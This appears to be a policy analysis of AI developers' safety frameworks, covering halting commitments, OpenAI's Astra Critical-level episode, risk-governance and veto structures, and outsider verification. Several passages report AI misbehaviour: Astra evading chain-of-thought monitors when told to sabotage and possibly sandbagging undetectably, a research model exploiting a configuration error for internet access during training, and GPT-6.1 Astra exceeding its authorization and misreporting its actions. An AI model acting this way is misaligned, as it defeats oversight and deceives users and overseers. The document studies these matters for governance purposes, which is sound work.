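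SaferAI found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" throughout the frameworks, including in passages about pausing development. A sentence like "We may restrict access as appropriate" doesn't require any result. Companies have a sensible reason to want flexibility, because someone who writes a rule two years before the danger arises can't know exactly which measure will suit it, and a rigid rule could force the company to take a useless precaution. But a company can leave the choice of measure open and still make the result compulsory, for example by writing "We will keep the model from users until we have cut the risk to this level, by whatever means work best."

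Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should try to keep its recommendations "targeted and non-disruptive" when it asks for more to be done about a risk. Most organisations would want that, and it may keep the group from recommending a full stop when a small fix would do. But anyone who objects to a full stop can also cite this wording.

Other duties are loose because nobody has yet worked out the safeguards. In the versions SaferAI graded, Anthropic had not defined its security or misuse standards for ASL-4, G42 had not detailed its safeguards against misuse for its highest level, and Google DeepMind was still "actively researching" how to handle models at its highest misalignment level. OpenAI described its security controls for High in detail but gave none for Critical. Companies usually describe their protections well for models they already have, but poorly for the models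 that would worry them most.

OpenAI's instruction to halt is a reasonable answer to this problem, because the company has to stop if it reaches the danger before it has a plan. But under a literal reading of "specified", the halt ends once OpenAI has written down a standard that would be good enough. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the standard or have outsiders approve it. The separate duty to have adequate safeguards during development still applies, but OpenAI also decides whether it has met that duty.

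### When a competitor is less careful

Marginal-risk clauses allow a company to weaken its protections because of what another company has done. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI might then release even a model it considered a critical risk, whereas under its previous framework it would not have released anything above "medium". Under a similar provision in Version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if its own contribution to the risk would be small.

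The invented figures used earlier illustrate the argument for these clauses. Twenty groups a year attempt an attack, and 0.5 percent would succeed if nothing stopped them. Suppose a rival's model offers the necessary help with no safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.1 a year, and it stays close to 0.1 even if OpenAI blocks 90 percent of attempts to get that help from its own model, because the attackers can use the rival's. In that case, OpenAI's safeguards protect almost nobody but still inconvenience its legitimate customers.

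But a third and a fourth company can make the same calculation, and each can truthfully say that it is adding very little risk. If the rival later fixes its model, the risk stays at 0.1 as long as any other company's safeguards are still down. SaferAI warns that standards could weaken collectively in this way. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps, because OpenAI would have to improve when the rival did. However, OpenAI can compare itself only with safeguards it can see, and it would gain from a lenient comparison.

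A competitor's conduct can also affect the decision less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether the safeguards for any High model are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning comparable models from other companies. OpenAI attaches none of the marginal-risk conditions to this step. It could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already available, and present the result as an ordinary finding that the risk is low enough, without publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

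### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, extended this reasoning from safeguards to pauses. Anthropic had promised to pause training more capable models if it could not provide the required protections. It no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. SaferAI gave the halting clause in the older text 50 percent, and the new one would probably score lower.

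Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also thought that a single company could not meet some of the higher-level requirements alone. For example, protecting a model's weights against the most capable states would probably require a government's help. A company that kept a requirement it could not meet would have to either stop indefinitely or break its commitment.

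Critics replied that the old promise mattered because it would have applied under competitive pressure. Stopping for a while does less harm to a company with a comfortable lead than to one in a close race, so the new condition keeps the promise for the cases in which it is easiest to honour. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Chris Painter of METR thought the change understandable but worried that if a company no longer has fixed points at which it must stop, the danger might rise gradually with no single moment that causes alarm.

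Both sides have a point, depending on how long the pause would be. Anthropic's argument is strong against a pause of a year or more, in which competitors could overtake it and might ignore its example. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks to finish a set of safeguards, which is more common and would rarely cause a company to lose its place at the frontier. The new condition doesn't distinguish between the two. If Anthropic is right that no company can safely stop alone, that is a reason for rules that bind all of them, which Karnofsky hoped voluntary commitments would lead to.

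Anthropic can still choose to pause, though it has not promised to. Later revisions of its framework, up to Version 3.3 in May, changed what counts as reaching a threshold, for example with new descriptions of the CB-2 and AI research levels.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI became the first company to test a halting clause in public. It was still using Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In May 2026 it had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address new legal requirements, but it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

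| Date (2026) | OpenAI's conclusion | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex is its first model to treat as High for hacking | Releases the model with cyber safeguards |
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical for hacking | Pauses internal Astra work that falls short of stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Astra "may" be Critical | Discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
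| 28 August | Its new security requirements for the large run are in place | Restarts the run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Announces limits on access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Its leadership has approved the safeguards | Begins to release Astra |

OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its 7 August conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and experts' views. It tightened security around Astra, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, while other work on Astra continued.

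OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security standard, but "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. If the new monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page staff, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covered.

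OpenAI then gathered more evidence about what Astra could do. In one test, its experts had the model attack a widely used web browser without offering it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours. The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

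In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, though it could have cited Irregular's report as a reason to classify Astra lower. This counts in the company's favour.

### Whether the conduct matched the text

The framework requires additional safeguards during development for a model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI's conduct fits this requirement reasonably well. It added security controls and monitoring as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, and it held back work that didn't comply.

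Outsiders have less evidence about whether those safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, and OpenAI has further filters behind the model's own refusals. But OpenAI did not publish the figure it had set as sufficient, so outsiders cannot tell how far 91.5 percent was above the standard, or whether it was below the standard and other measures made up the difference.

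The evidence on monitoring was also mixed. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra controlled what it wrote there better than its predecessor did, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. It also concluded that if the model secretly underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". But a monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught all of its successful attacks on a decoy target, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. In Version 2, OpenAI had listed a "potential response" to High or Critical models that can undermine their own safeguards, which is to require that the case for those safeguards hold up against that ability. This wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI was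 obliged to apply the requirement to Astra.

Whether OpenAI complied with the instruction to halt is harder to assess. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI as slowing Astra's development "as required by" its framework, but the framework's word is "halt", and OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. OpenAI could argue that the instruction applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level, which it did not announce Astra had done until 1 September. It could also argue that by that date it had specified the needed safeguards, so it no longer had a reason to stop.

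The first defence works only because OpenAI did not attach a precautionary trigger to the instruction to halt. For 25 days it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it continued some training under stricter controls. For biology, OpenAI applies the High safeguards without proof. If it had treated its doubt about Astra the same way, it would have had to stop on 7 August. The timing is also awkward, because the large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, and four days later it announced that Astra itself had reached the level at which development should halt.

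The second defence may well be correct, but outsiders can't confirm it. OpenAI described its new requirements in blog posts and the system card. They include isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model and a check on the model's alignment before staff can use it. OpenAI published a standard for High, but it has not published one for Critical that outsiders could compare these requirements with. Outsiders can conclude only that OpenAI slowed down considerably, that it tied the restart to new requirements, and that the text is too loose to establish whether OpenAI kept its promise.

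OpenAI attributed its two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra was not involved, and its broader slowdown to both the incident and the evidence about Astra. After another incident on 20 September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company is clearly willing to stop work after a model has done something alarming. There is much less evidence that it will stop before that happens, which is the purpose of a threshold.

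OpenAI's limits on release were more straightforward. At launch, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work. The framework allows this approach because one of the arguments it accepts against misuse is that only trustworthy people have access.

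### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to suit more capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. The update was arguably overdue, because OpenAI had said in Version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. That was only an expectation, so OpenAI did not break a commitment when it declared Astra Critical and released it under the old text. But the expected update would have been the natural place to set out what a Critical standard requires.

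OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by 18 November 2026. The latest safety announcements it listed in early November included a system for stopping AI workloads, but no framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which appeared on 18 November, describes the company's current practice, including how it trains models in isolated environments and monitors released ones. According to IT之家, this now includes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures could make a future halt faster and easier to justify, but they don't determine when OpenAI has to order one.

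The question may come up again in biology. OpenAI is preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level there, and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to work out what such a model could do and how to test for it. For that model, as for Astra, Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

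## Who can stop a release: risk functions and veto power

A framework's instruction to halt takes effect only when somebody gives the order. At OpenAI, only the company's leaders can give it, and they also answer for its commercial results. They may well decide correctly, but other industries have learned not to let the same people push for a product, judge its dangers and check that judgment. Those industries usually divide the work among three groups.

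### Owners, challengers and auditors

Bankers call the arrangement the three lines of defence. The first line is the managers who take risks. A head of lending who wants to expand into commercial property, for example, is responsible for the risk that borrowers will default. The second line is the risk department, under a chief risk officer. Its staff check the head of lending's estimates and tell her and her superiors when they think she is wrong. The third line is the internal auditors, who examine whether the first two did their jobs.

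Campos and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the same separation. In their scheme, each serious risk has a named senior manager as its owner. Another executive runs the risk process, with a central team that tracks risks, challenges managers and prepares information for the board. Internal auditors report to a committee of the board, so the managers they investigate can't easily pressure them. Outside auditors add technical expertise that the internal ones may lack.

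At an AI company, the executive in charge of a new model might be responsible for the risk that it helps a novice make a weapon. The risk team would review the biology tests and object if the testers had given up too early. Auditors could later check whether anyone had acted on the objection.

Campos and colleagues insist that the chief risk officer should not own risks or make decisions about them, because that would give her a conflict of interest. An executive who approved a release in March will find it hard to argue in June that the tests behind it were weak, and if she makes the decisions, nobody of her rank has the job of disagreeing. They expect deadlines and performance targets to override safety unless someone separate has the job of challenging decisions. They also warn that bad news tends to get lost on its way up a company, because people at every level have reasons to report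 good news. A risk team that reports directly to the board can avoid some of that loss.

A company could still give its chief risk officer the power to stop a release. Stopping a release is also a decision, but it is a much narrower power than deciding to launch. An officer who can only refuse has no product of her own to defend and gets no credit when a launch goes well. The company could also make her refusal temporary, so that the release waits until a board committee has heard both sides and ruled. She would remain a challenger, and the board would make the decision. Campos and colleagues don't go this far. In their proposal, the officer advises and challenges, and the board is relied on to act.

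A temporary veto limits the harm if a risk officer with nothing to gain from a launch refuses too often, because an unreasonable refusal delays the release only until the committee meets. A permanent veto held by one person would be much harder to defend.

### Advising, approving, vetoing and overriding

Company documents use similar language for several different powers. Suppose a trial of how much a model helps with biology is inconclusive, the release is due on Tuesday, and the head of risk thinks the release should be delayed.

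If a risk officer can only advise, she can write a memo to the chief executive, who should read it but can release the model anyway.

If a release needs approval from the head of the risk function, she can refuse to sign. If the chief executive can sign in her place, her refusal amounts to formal advice. If the two of them approve releases jointly and no rule covers disagreement, the more powerful one will probably prevail.

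A risk officer has the power to *veto* a release if the people who want it can't go ahead once she refuses, though they may be able to appeal to the board.

To *override* is to reverse somebody else's decision, whether that decision was to approve a release or to refuse it. A board that can stop a release approved by the chief executive can usually also permit one that the head of risk refused, but companies tend to mention only the power to stop releases.

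Four questions help to tell a real veto from advice with an impressive title.

A head of risk's refusal to approve a release may not last if the chief executive can replace her. In banks and listed companies, reporting to the board gives internal auditors some protection. A risk officer needs something similar, such as a rule that only the board can remove her.

The power to overrule a refusal should belong to someone who does not own the product. It also matters who can amend the policy, because a company can remove an inconvenient veto by rewriting the document that grants it.

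Under a real veto, a release waits if nobody agrees to it. If the model instead goes out on schedule unless someone objects in time, a late report, a holiday or an ambiguous test makes release more likely. A company could build the right default into its systems as well as its rules. In security plans published in 2024, Anthropic proposed requiring more than one person to authorize staff access to a model's weights. The same technique could block a launch until the head of risk entered her approval.

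The decision should leave a record that an outsider could later read, though the record doesn't have to be public. If nobody wrote down that the head of risk objected, an auditor who arrives a year later can't tell whether the company overruled her or everyone agreed.

### The bodies at five companies

The table covers these questions, except the one about appointment, for the bodies at five companies. It draws mainly on the governance provisions that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes from the 2025 texts, including Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, Version 2 of OpenAI's and Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. The entry on Anthropic's Trust includes changes from April 2026.

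| Body | Power | Who can overrule it | Does a release wait for its agreement? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves, together with the chief executive | Unclear if the two disagree | Probably, on a literal reading | Decisions go to the board and the Trust |
| Anthropic, board | Approves changes to the policy and receives reports on models | No other body named | No | Summaries of test results are public |
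| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advises on policy changes, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Not stated | No | Risk Reports are public, with redactions |
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Leadership | No | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, both internal |
| OpenAI, leadership | Approves | The board | Yes | Reasons for major releases are public |
| OpenAI, board and its Safety and Security Committee | The committee reviews and the board can override | No other body named | No | No public record promised |
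| G42, Frontier AI Governance Board | Oversees the framework and probably advises and challenges managers | Not clear | Not clear | Internal reports at least every six months |
| Google DeepMind, "appropriate" governance bodies | Review | Not stated | Not stated | None specified |
| Microsoft, designated senior executives | Own the risks and decide | Not clear | Yes, as the decision-makers | Risk classifications are public |

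Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having a veto. GovAI traces the post to the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023, and the company committed to maintaining the post in the 2025 text. The officer's duties included approving relevant decisions to train or deploy models. After reading the reports on a model, the chief executive and the officer would "make the ultimate determination". Read literally, this requires both of them to agree, so either one could stop a release. It could also mean that they discuss the decision and the chief executive makes the final call. An outsider can't tell from the text which reading is correct, and the difference would matter only if the two disagreed.

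SaferAI could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. Anthropic made that harder to answer in October 2024 by giving the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder can probably refuse the chief executive more safely than an ordinary employee can. But a chief science officer has a large stake in the research he would have to stop, which is the conflict of interest that the three lines are supposed to prevent.

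The officer also needs a standard to apply. Under Version 2.2, he could point out that a model lacked the safeguards it required. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps governance commitments that Anthropic calls similar to the earlier ones. But its Risk Reports now explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. An officer who wanted to refuse on those grounds would have to argue that the company had weighed the benefits wrongly, and a chief executive can claim to know at least as much about that as the officer does.

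The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it gave the Trust the power to elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The Trust can use this power to influence who runs the company, but it is a slow way to stop a particular model. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic also had to send the Trust its deployment decision, the safeguards report and any feedback before deploying a model. The Trust could object but had no right to delay the release.

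In April 2026, Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power. Anthropic must brief it regularly, and the Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewer, so it can veto a reviewer, but these powers don't include a veto over the release.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy showed why it matters who can amend it. The rewrite weakened the company's promise to pause, and nobody had to overrule the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the earlier rules, the board approved changes to the policy and the company consulted the Trust. This is a reasonable safeguard against a chief executive acting alone, but not against a change that the company's leadership and board both want.

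At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations but cannot block a release. Leadership can decide without the group's participation and is also responsible for accepting any remaining risk. The clause SaferAI quotes doesn't limit such decisions to emergencies, where they would be understandable because there might not be time for a meeting.

The main check on OpenAI's leadership is its board. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority to halt a release a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. On paper, this is stronger than any power Anthropic's Trust has over a release. But a release stops only if the committee acts, so if it hears about a problem late, or only in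 summary, the model goes out on leadership's approval.

OpenAI's default in favour of stopping applies much lower in the organisation. Under the 30-minute rule it announced in August 2026, staff are expected to pause work after a serious security alert that they can't dismiss, without needing approval from the top. It isn't clear how well such rules work in practice. In the incident of 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule may not have covered that run, since OpenAI had described it in connection with its work on Astra.

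G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, was the only one of the twelve companies with a formal risk committee at management level. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of these jobs involves building or selling models, which is a good sign. SaferAI thought it plausible that the board advises and challenges managers, but gave it only half marks for this.

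Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, is less specific than Version 2.0 about who reviews a model that has reached a threshold. Version 2.0 named three bodies that might do so: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still be doing this work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body's approval to check for.

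Microsoft delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives, but it is less clear who can challenge their decisions. SaferAI found the responsibilities of the company's chief responsible AI officer poorly defined. Microsoft also subjects its framework to independent internal audit, though the auditors may check only whether staff followed the procedures.

Two companies outside the table show how widely practice varies. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. At Amazon, the team that runs the tests reports a crossed threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president is therefore among the first to hear that the model may be too dangerous, but has a strong interest in finding that it isn't.

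None of the governance provisions that SaferAI discusses protects a risk officer or committee member from dismissal for refusing a release. Several companies protect employees who report problems. Anthropic, for example, promised that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously and without retaliation, and that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct could reach the board. That helps someone who notices a breach, but it would not obviously help an officer who followed the rules, refused a release, and lost the chief executive's confidence.

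### What the governance scores measure

The companies' best governance practices combined would have scored 75 percent, the highest such figure in SaferAI's four areas, but the median company scored 20 percent. SaferAI suggests that companies have failed to adopt known practices, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out risk committees and audits long ago, whereas nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis. The table gives the scores of the same five companies and the medians for all twelve.

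| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 38% | 12% | 25% | 20% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Committee that advises management | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
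| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Board committee on risk | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Most companies have written down how they decide whether to release a model, but far fewer have made it anyone's job to challenge that decision. Anthropic has an officer but no standing committee to advise him, while OpenAI has a committee but no officer, so each could fill its largest gap by copying the other.

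The scores do not measure veto power, because none of the twenty governance criteria directly measures whether anyone can block a release against management's wishes. OpenAI earned 90 percent for an advisory committee that its leadership can leave out of a decision, because the criterion measures whether the committee exists and advises. Anthropic earned 75 percent for an executive risk officer who helps make the final decision, which Campos and colleagues think such an officer shouldn't do. The officer criterion accounts for only about 3 percent of the governance score, so a company could do well without one.

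The study also covers only what companies published. Microsoft and Amazon, as large listed companies, have audit committees and risk departments, which they may apply to AI without saying so in a framework. A score of zero therefore suggests that a company has made no public promise to have someone perform the role, though someone there may already do so.

### Whether strong risk functions reduce risk

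All of this assumes that a strong risk function makes a company safer, and some of the best-known evidence comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at more than seventy of the largest listed US bank holding companies. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive with a high salary relative to the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and active.

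Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better results and lower tail risk (the danger of extreme losses) during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

The study is encouraging, but it can't show by itself that the risk officers caused the difference, because banks choose their own risk functions. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, and its bank would then have been safer even without the officer. Using the previous year's score helps rule out the possibility that losses led banks to change their risk functions, but it doesn't account for the board's caution.

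The findings may also apply poorly to AI companies. A bank's risk officer can compare a proposed loan with decades of defaults, and if the loan goes bad, the bank's shareholders lose money. An AI company's risk officer has no such record to support her objections. The company would also have less financial reason to listen to her, since most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no connection to it.

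Even so, the index suggests some things to look for. Besides checking whether a bank had a chief risk officer, Ellul and Yerramilli used the officer's rank and pay as signs of whether other executives had to take the officer seriously. Without revealing anything about its models, an AI company could disclose comparable facts, such as whom its risk officer reports to, how large the risk team is, and how often the team has delayed a release.

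### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra appears to show that someone at the company can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it had dropped the plan. A company would normally want a new model to present at such an event.

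Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the best account of why the company shelved the release. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used external tools when this was unsafe. It also deceived users more often than its predecessor, for instance by misreporting its own actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports Jain as saying that the model had done worse on two safety evaluations, which the article does not identify.

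The model had improved in one respect, becoming less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint describes this as a trade-off, which is plausible because a model that keeps going when a task gets hard may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

None of these reports says who made the decision. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained it, but she may have made it, recommended it, or merely agreed with it. Leadership may have accepted advice from the Safety Advisory Group not to release the model, or decided without the group. The board's committee may have insisted, or product leaders may have concluded that the model wasn't good enough to sell. Only some of these would involve a veto, and the public record doesn't show that anyone used one. By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, it said that its leadership had approved the safeguards.

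It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework had much to do with it. OpenAI's thresholds cover biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and a model that misreports its work to a user doesn't cross any of them. The framework also lists "research categories", such as deliberately underperforming on tests and getting around safety mechanisms, but these are areas where OpenAI thinks the risks or the tests are still poorly understood. Jain referred to an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment in models that the company ships. OpenAI has not published that bar, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

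The decision still counts in OpenAI's favour, because it gave up a planned launch at an awkward time on the basis of its own tests. But a veto is meant for harder decisions than this one. The faults that worried the safety team would also have annoyed customers, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra. A harder case would be a model that did well on every commercial measure but gave too much help with a biological weapon. The head of safety and the head of product would then want different things, and the outcome would show which of them could prevail.

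In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection would apply even if the company had an ideal risk officer, because the strongest internal veto belongs to people whom the company employs or its board selects, and they can apply only the standard the company has adopted.

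Anthropic takes a similar view of the long run, writing in Version 3.4 of its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue for the safety of their models, and whether the arguments were good enough. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors could do some of this work under voluntary agreements until governments arrange it. Such a body would pass the test about appointment more easily than any of the bodies in the table, because no AI company could dismiss its members. But it would have to judge the model largely on evidence that the company chose to give it.

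## What outsiders can check from documents and query access

Most outsiders never see a company's internal evidence, but they can read what the company publishes and query a model once it is on sale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which they call valuable but insufficient. How much these sources can show depends on what the outsider wants to know, because "the company kept its commitment" combines several claims that need different evidence.

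### Six claims inside one promise

Suppose a company has promised to have certain protections in place before it releases a model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. It then releases a new model and announces that it has kept the promise. The table splits this announcement into six claims and lists the least access an outsider would need to check each one.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Least access that supplies it |
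|---|---|---|
| The threshold was clear | The framework in force that day, with its definitions and its rule for uncertain results | Public documents |
| The company ran the test on time | Dated logs that identify the version of the model | Company records |
| The model was above, or below, the threshold | Above: a test in which the model succeeds. Below: a failed test, plus proof that the testers tried hard on the right version | Above: query access. Below: query access with safeguards off and company records, and possibly model internals |
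| The right body decided | Minutes, signed approvals and any objections | Company records and staff |
| The company acted before release | Dated records of when each protection went live | Company records, unless customers can see the action for themselves |
| The action works | Serious attempts to defeat the protection | Query access for safeguards against misuse; company records and a security test for protections against theft |

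Company records could settle whether the test was on time, whether the right body decided, and whether the company acted before release, because these three claims concern dates and people. The only claim in the table that might require access to the model's internals is that the model was below the threshold.

The table applies only if the records are genuine. A company could backdate a log or leave out an awkward memo, and an outsider who sees only what the company hands over may not notice. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit might give, and they think the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

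Some of the claims can be true while others are false. For example, a company that tests a harmless model a week late has broken its commitment without endangering anyone. A company could also follow every procedure, and so arguably keep its commitment, but install a filter that is too easy to bypass to protect anyone.

### What the published record can settle

Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company kept a commitment using only public documents. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the 2023 text with the policy in force when Opus 4 was released and found no public definition of ASL-4.

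An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed how its safety levels worked in October 2024. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations" (tests that would show a model approaching a threshold) and that the new text didn't include these in detail. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history rather than in the main list of changes.

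Anthropic had promised to publish a definition, so anyone could check whether it did. The documents show that Anthropic didn't fully do what it promised in 2023, but also that it withdrew the promise before the date arrived. Whether this broke a commitment depends on whether a company may cancel one by revising a document, and more evidence wouldn't settle that.

Outsiders can also judge the quality of a framework from its text. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes criteria for this, such as whether the company explains how its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk acceptable, and whether it leaves a safety margin in case its tests miss something. Independent researchers can answer such questions in a survey. The paper also proposes audits, in which a third party sees confidential information and speaks to key staff. That access matters because the rubric defines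 effectiveness as how well a framework would control risk *if the company followed it*, so a company could earn an A for effectiveness without following its framework.

Companies also publish reports on particular models, which give outsiders more direct evidence of what happened. When OpenAI disclosed that it had counted Astra's refusals as correct answers on a biology test, readers could see that a score of 90 percent overstated how much the model had answered correctly. But readers can only reinterpret results that the company chose to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point about his own company in a September 2026 essay, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

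Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, values these reports because they often contain things that embarrass the company, but he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. Both points seem right. An admission in a published report is good evidence because the company had little reason to invent it, but the absence of one is weak evidence because outsiders can't tell whether the company had nothing to admit or left it out.

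### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Query access lets an outsider produce new evidence, mostly about capabilities. This evidence is much stronger when it shows that a model has a capability than when it suggests that the model lacks one.

Completing a difficult task shows that a model can do it, provided the tester confirms that nobody helped the model and that it hadn't memorized the answer. The tester doesn't need to know how the model was trained or inspect its weights. If the model fails, it may be incapable of the task or may have failed for another reason.

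The most common alternative explanation is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers may have written poor instructions, given the model no tools, or stopped too soon. In OpenAI's own test, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser. An outsider with a budget for one day of computing would have recorded a failure and might have reported that the model couldn't produce such an attack.

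Active safeguards can also make a model fail a test, since a refusal may hide a capability. This matters more if the threshold concerns what a thief could do with the model than if the outsider only wants to know what customers can get from the product today.

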